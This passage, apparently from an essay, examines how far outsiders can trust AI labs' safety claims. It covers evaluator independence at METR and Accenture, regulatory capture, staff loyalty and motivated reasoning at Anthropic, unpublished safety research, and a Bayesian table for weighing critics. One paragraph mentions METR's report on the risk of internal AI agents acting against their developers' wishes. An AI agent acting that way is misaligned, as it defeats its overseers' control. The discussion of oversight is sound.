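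Accenture is an odd choice by that standard. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is huge and has many other sources of income, but it is supposed to assess Anthropic while making money by helping clients adopt Claude.

Gyges also objects to the arrangement with METR because METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and because Anthropic invited the evaluators in and can ask them to leave. The autumn assessment supports the first objection, since two and a half people could examine only a small part of such a company. If Anthropic expelled the evaluators, they could still tell the public, and the expulsion would look terrible. That protects METR against expulsion, but much less against slower replies to its questions or a few more redactions.

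Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they can still become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. One supervisor told Beim that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Supervisors depended on bankers for information and were reluctant to antagonise them. Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff every day will learn a great deal, but they will also make more friends there. Rotating evaluators between labs would help, and so would letting a second evaluator repeat part of the work, as in Gujarat.

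### The split over Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and that many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. For years, the people best able to judge Anthropic were therefore often friends or former colleagues of its staff, or people who hoped to work there.

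Some of them publicly turned against Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The MisAnthropic Statement came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on AI that builds better AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke to them. Anthropic told Nolan that it remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety.

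The split makes it harder to argue that friendship has silenced the whole community. But in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers didn't, critics objected at once, and the largest public break came only nine months later. Some people may have held back out of loyalty. Others may have changed their minds only after the summer's security incidents, or after seeing how fast AI research was accelerating. Dated private messages could help tell these explanations apart in a way that public statements can't.

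### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit in the late summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is about motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what is convenient. It does not accuse anyone of lying or of breaking a specific promise.

Anthropic justifies building the most powerful models partly by saying that it doesn't trust other companies to lead. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, that justification would weaken. Zarkesh argues that the company therefore has an incentive to think badly of its rivals. Individual employees have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may do harm. Colleagues who share this bias are unlikely to point it out. Zarkesh had doubts while at Anthropic, but recognised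 the extent of the bias only after leaving.

This kind of dependence is harder to remove than dependence on shares or free tokens. Someone could sell all their Anthropic shares and still need to believe that the last two years were well spent. It can also lead a lab's staff to mislead outsiders while being entirely honest with them.

Zarkesh's own case is limited evidence. People who leave a company are likely to have doubted it already, and Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic. The letter also followed three months of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety people and journalists, who could have shaped Zarkesh's opinions just as colleagues had before. A better test would be to survey employees about their views every few months and continue after they left. If people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job, also became more critical, that would support Zarkesh's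 account.

The letter does contain an idea that outsiders can check. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh regards this as a real gesture of good faith that could help labs agree on how to slow down, but concedes that OpenAI may favour a system based on those figures out of self-interest. If Anthropic's staff found a reason to dismiss every such gesture by a rival, including ones that went against the rival's own interests, motivated reasoning would be a good explanation.

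### Who chooses the questions

Some critics think labs also have a subtler advantage because they set the terms of debate. A lab decides what to put in a safety framework or risk report, and others spend weeks arguing about what it included. Both of METR's reviews, for example, concerned a section Anthropic had written on a topic Anthropic had defined. Commentators can criticize a lab's answer harshly without noticing that the lab left out a more important question.

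Cotra argues that labs' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important issues. She wants outside investigators to develop their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do, rather than check off the claims labs have already made.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk that AI agents used inside labs might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. An evaluator that works with four labs depends less on each of them and can name any that refuses to take part.

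### What outsiders can't see

Insiders reasonably reply that independent critics are often wrong because they know so little. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that safety mattered more there than people would guess from reading LessWrong or Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Many people worked on it, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse and biological weapons, and OpenAI did not publish most of their work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that quotes him, collects similar accounts from other labs. Labs have some innocent reasons for not publishing. Writing a paper takes time, and publishing some safety research could help people misuse a model or help a rival build a stronger one.

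An outsider who counts published papers will therefore underestimate such a lab. But insiders also disagree. The same post quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said the company published most of its research on threats to human survival, and Adler, who said he met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to those threats. Gao added that his own freedom might not be typical, and each of them had seen only part of a large company.

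A lab that feels misjudged controls the missing evidence, so it can publish more of it or show it to someone its critics trust. If it does neither, outsiders are entitled to stay doubtful, but not to assume the worst.

### Critics who gain from a lab's bad name

Judges can also be biased against a lab. A rival may win customers and recruits when Anthropic looks reckless. Campaign groups need donors and newsletters need readers, and alarm attracts both more easily than a finding that a lab did roughly what it promised. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and there would be less demand for its work if everyone trusted the companies' own benchmarks. These critics may still be right, but they have an interest in the verdict, as Anthropic's shareholders do.

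Listeners can partly correct for bias in either direction by asking how often a judge would reach the same verdict if it were wrong. Suppose Tarn's safeguards have a 20% chance of being bad, and a friendly evaluator publishes criticism in 40% of cases where a lab's safeguards are bad and 2% where they are good. The figures are 80% and 10% for a neutral evaluator, and 95% and 60% for a hostile campaigner.

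| Judge | Chance the safeguards are bad if the judge criticises them | Chance they are bad if the judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly evaluator | 83% | 13% |
| Neutral evaluator | 67% | 5% |
| Hostile campaigner | 28% | 3% |

Criticism is most damning when it comes from a friendly evaluator, who rarely offers it, while a campaigner's criticism is only weak evidence of a problem. Approval is more informative when it comes from the campaigner. The friendly evaluator's approval lowers the chance that Tarn's safeguards are flawed only from 20% to 13%, but if even the campaigner finds nothing to complain about, the safeguards are probably fine.

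If METR leans towards Anthropic, then its view that the July models might already have crossed the warning threshold deserves a lot of weight, and its agreement that the risk was low deserves less. But METR may not lean at all, and nobody knows its actual error rates.

These calculations matter most when a judge gives a verdict without evidence. If a campaigner cites a sentence in a system card and a test that contradicts it, readers can check both, so the campaigner's motives hardly matter.

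A critic's willingness to give credit is also informative. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) sets out six arguments for the company's approach before calling it deeply flawed. One is that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Zarkesh praises Anthropic for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving researchers onto safety. Someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic might concede a few small points to seem fair, but would have little reason to mention some of the best things anyone could say about the company.
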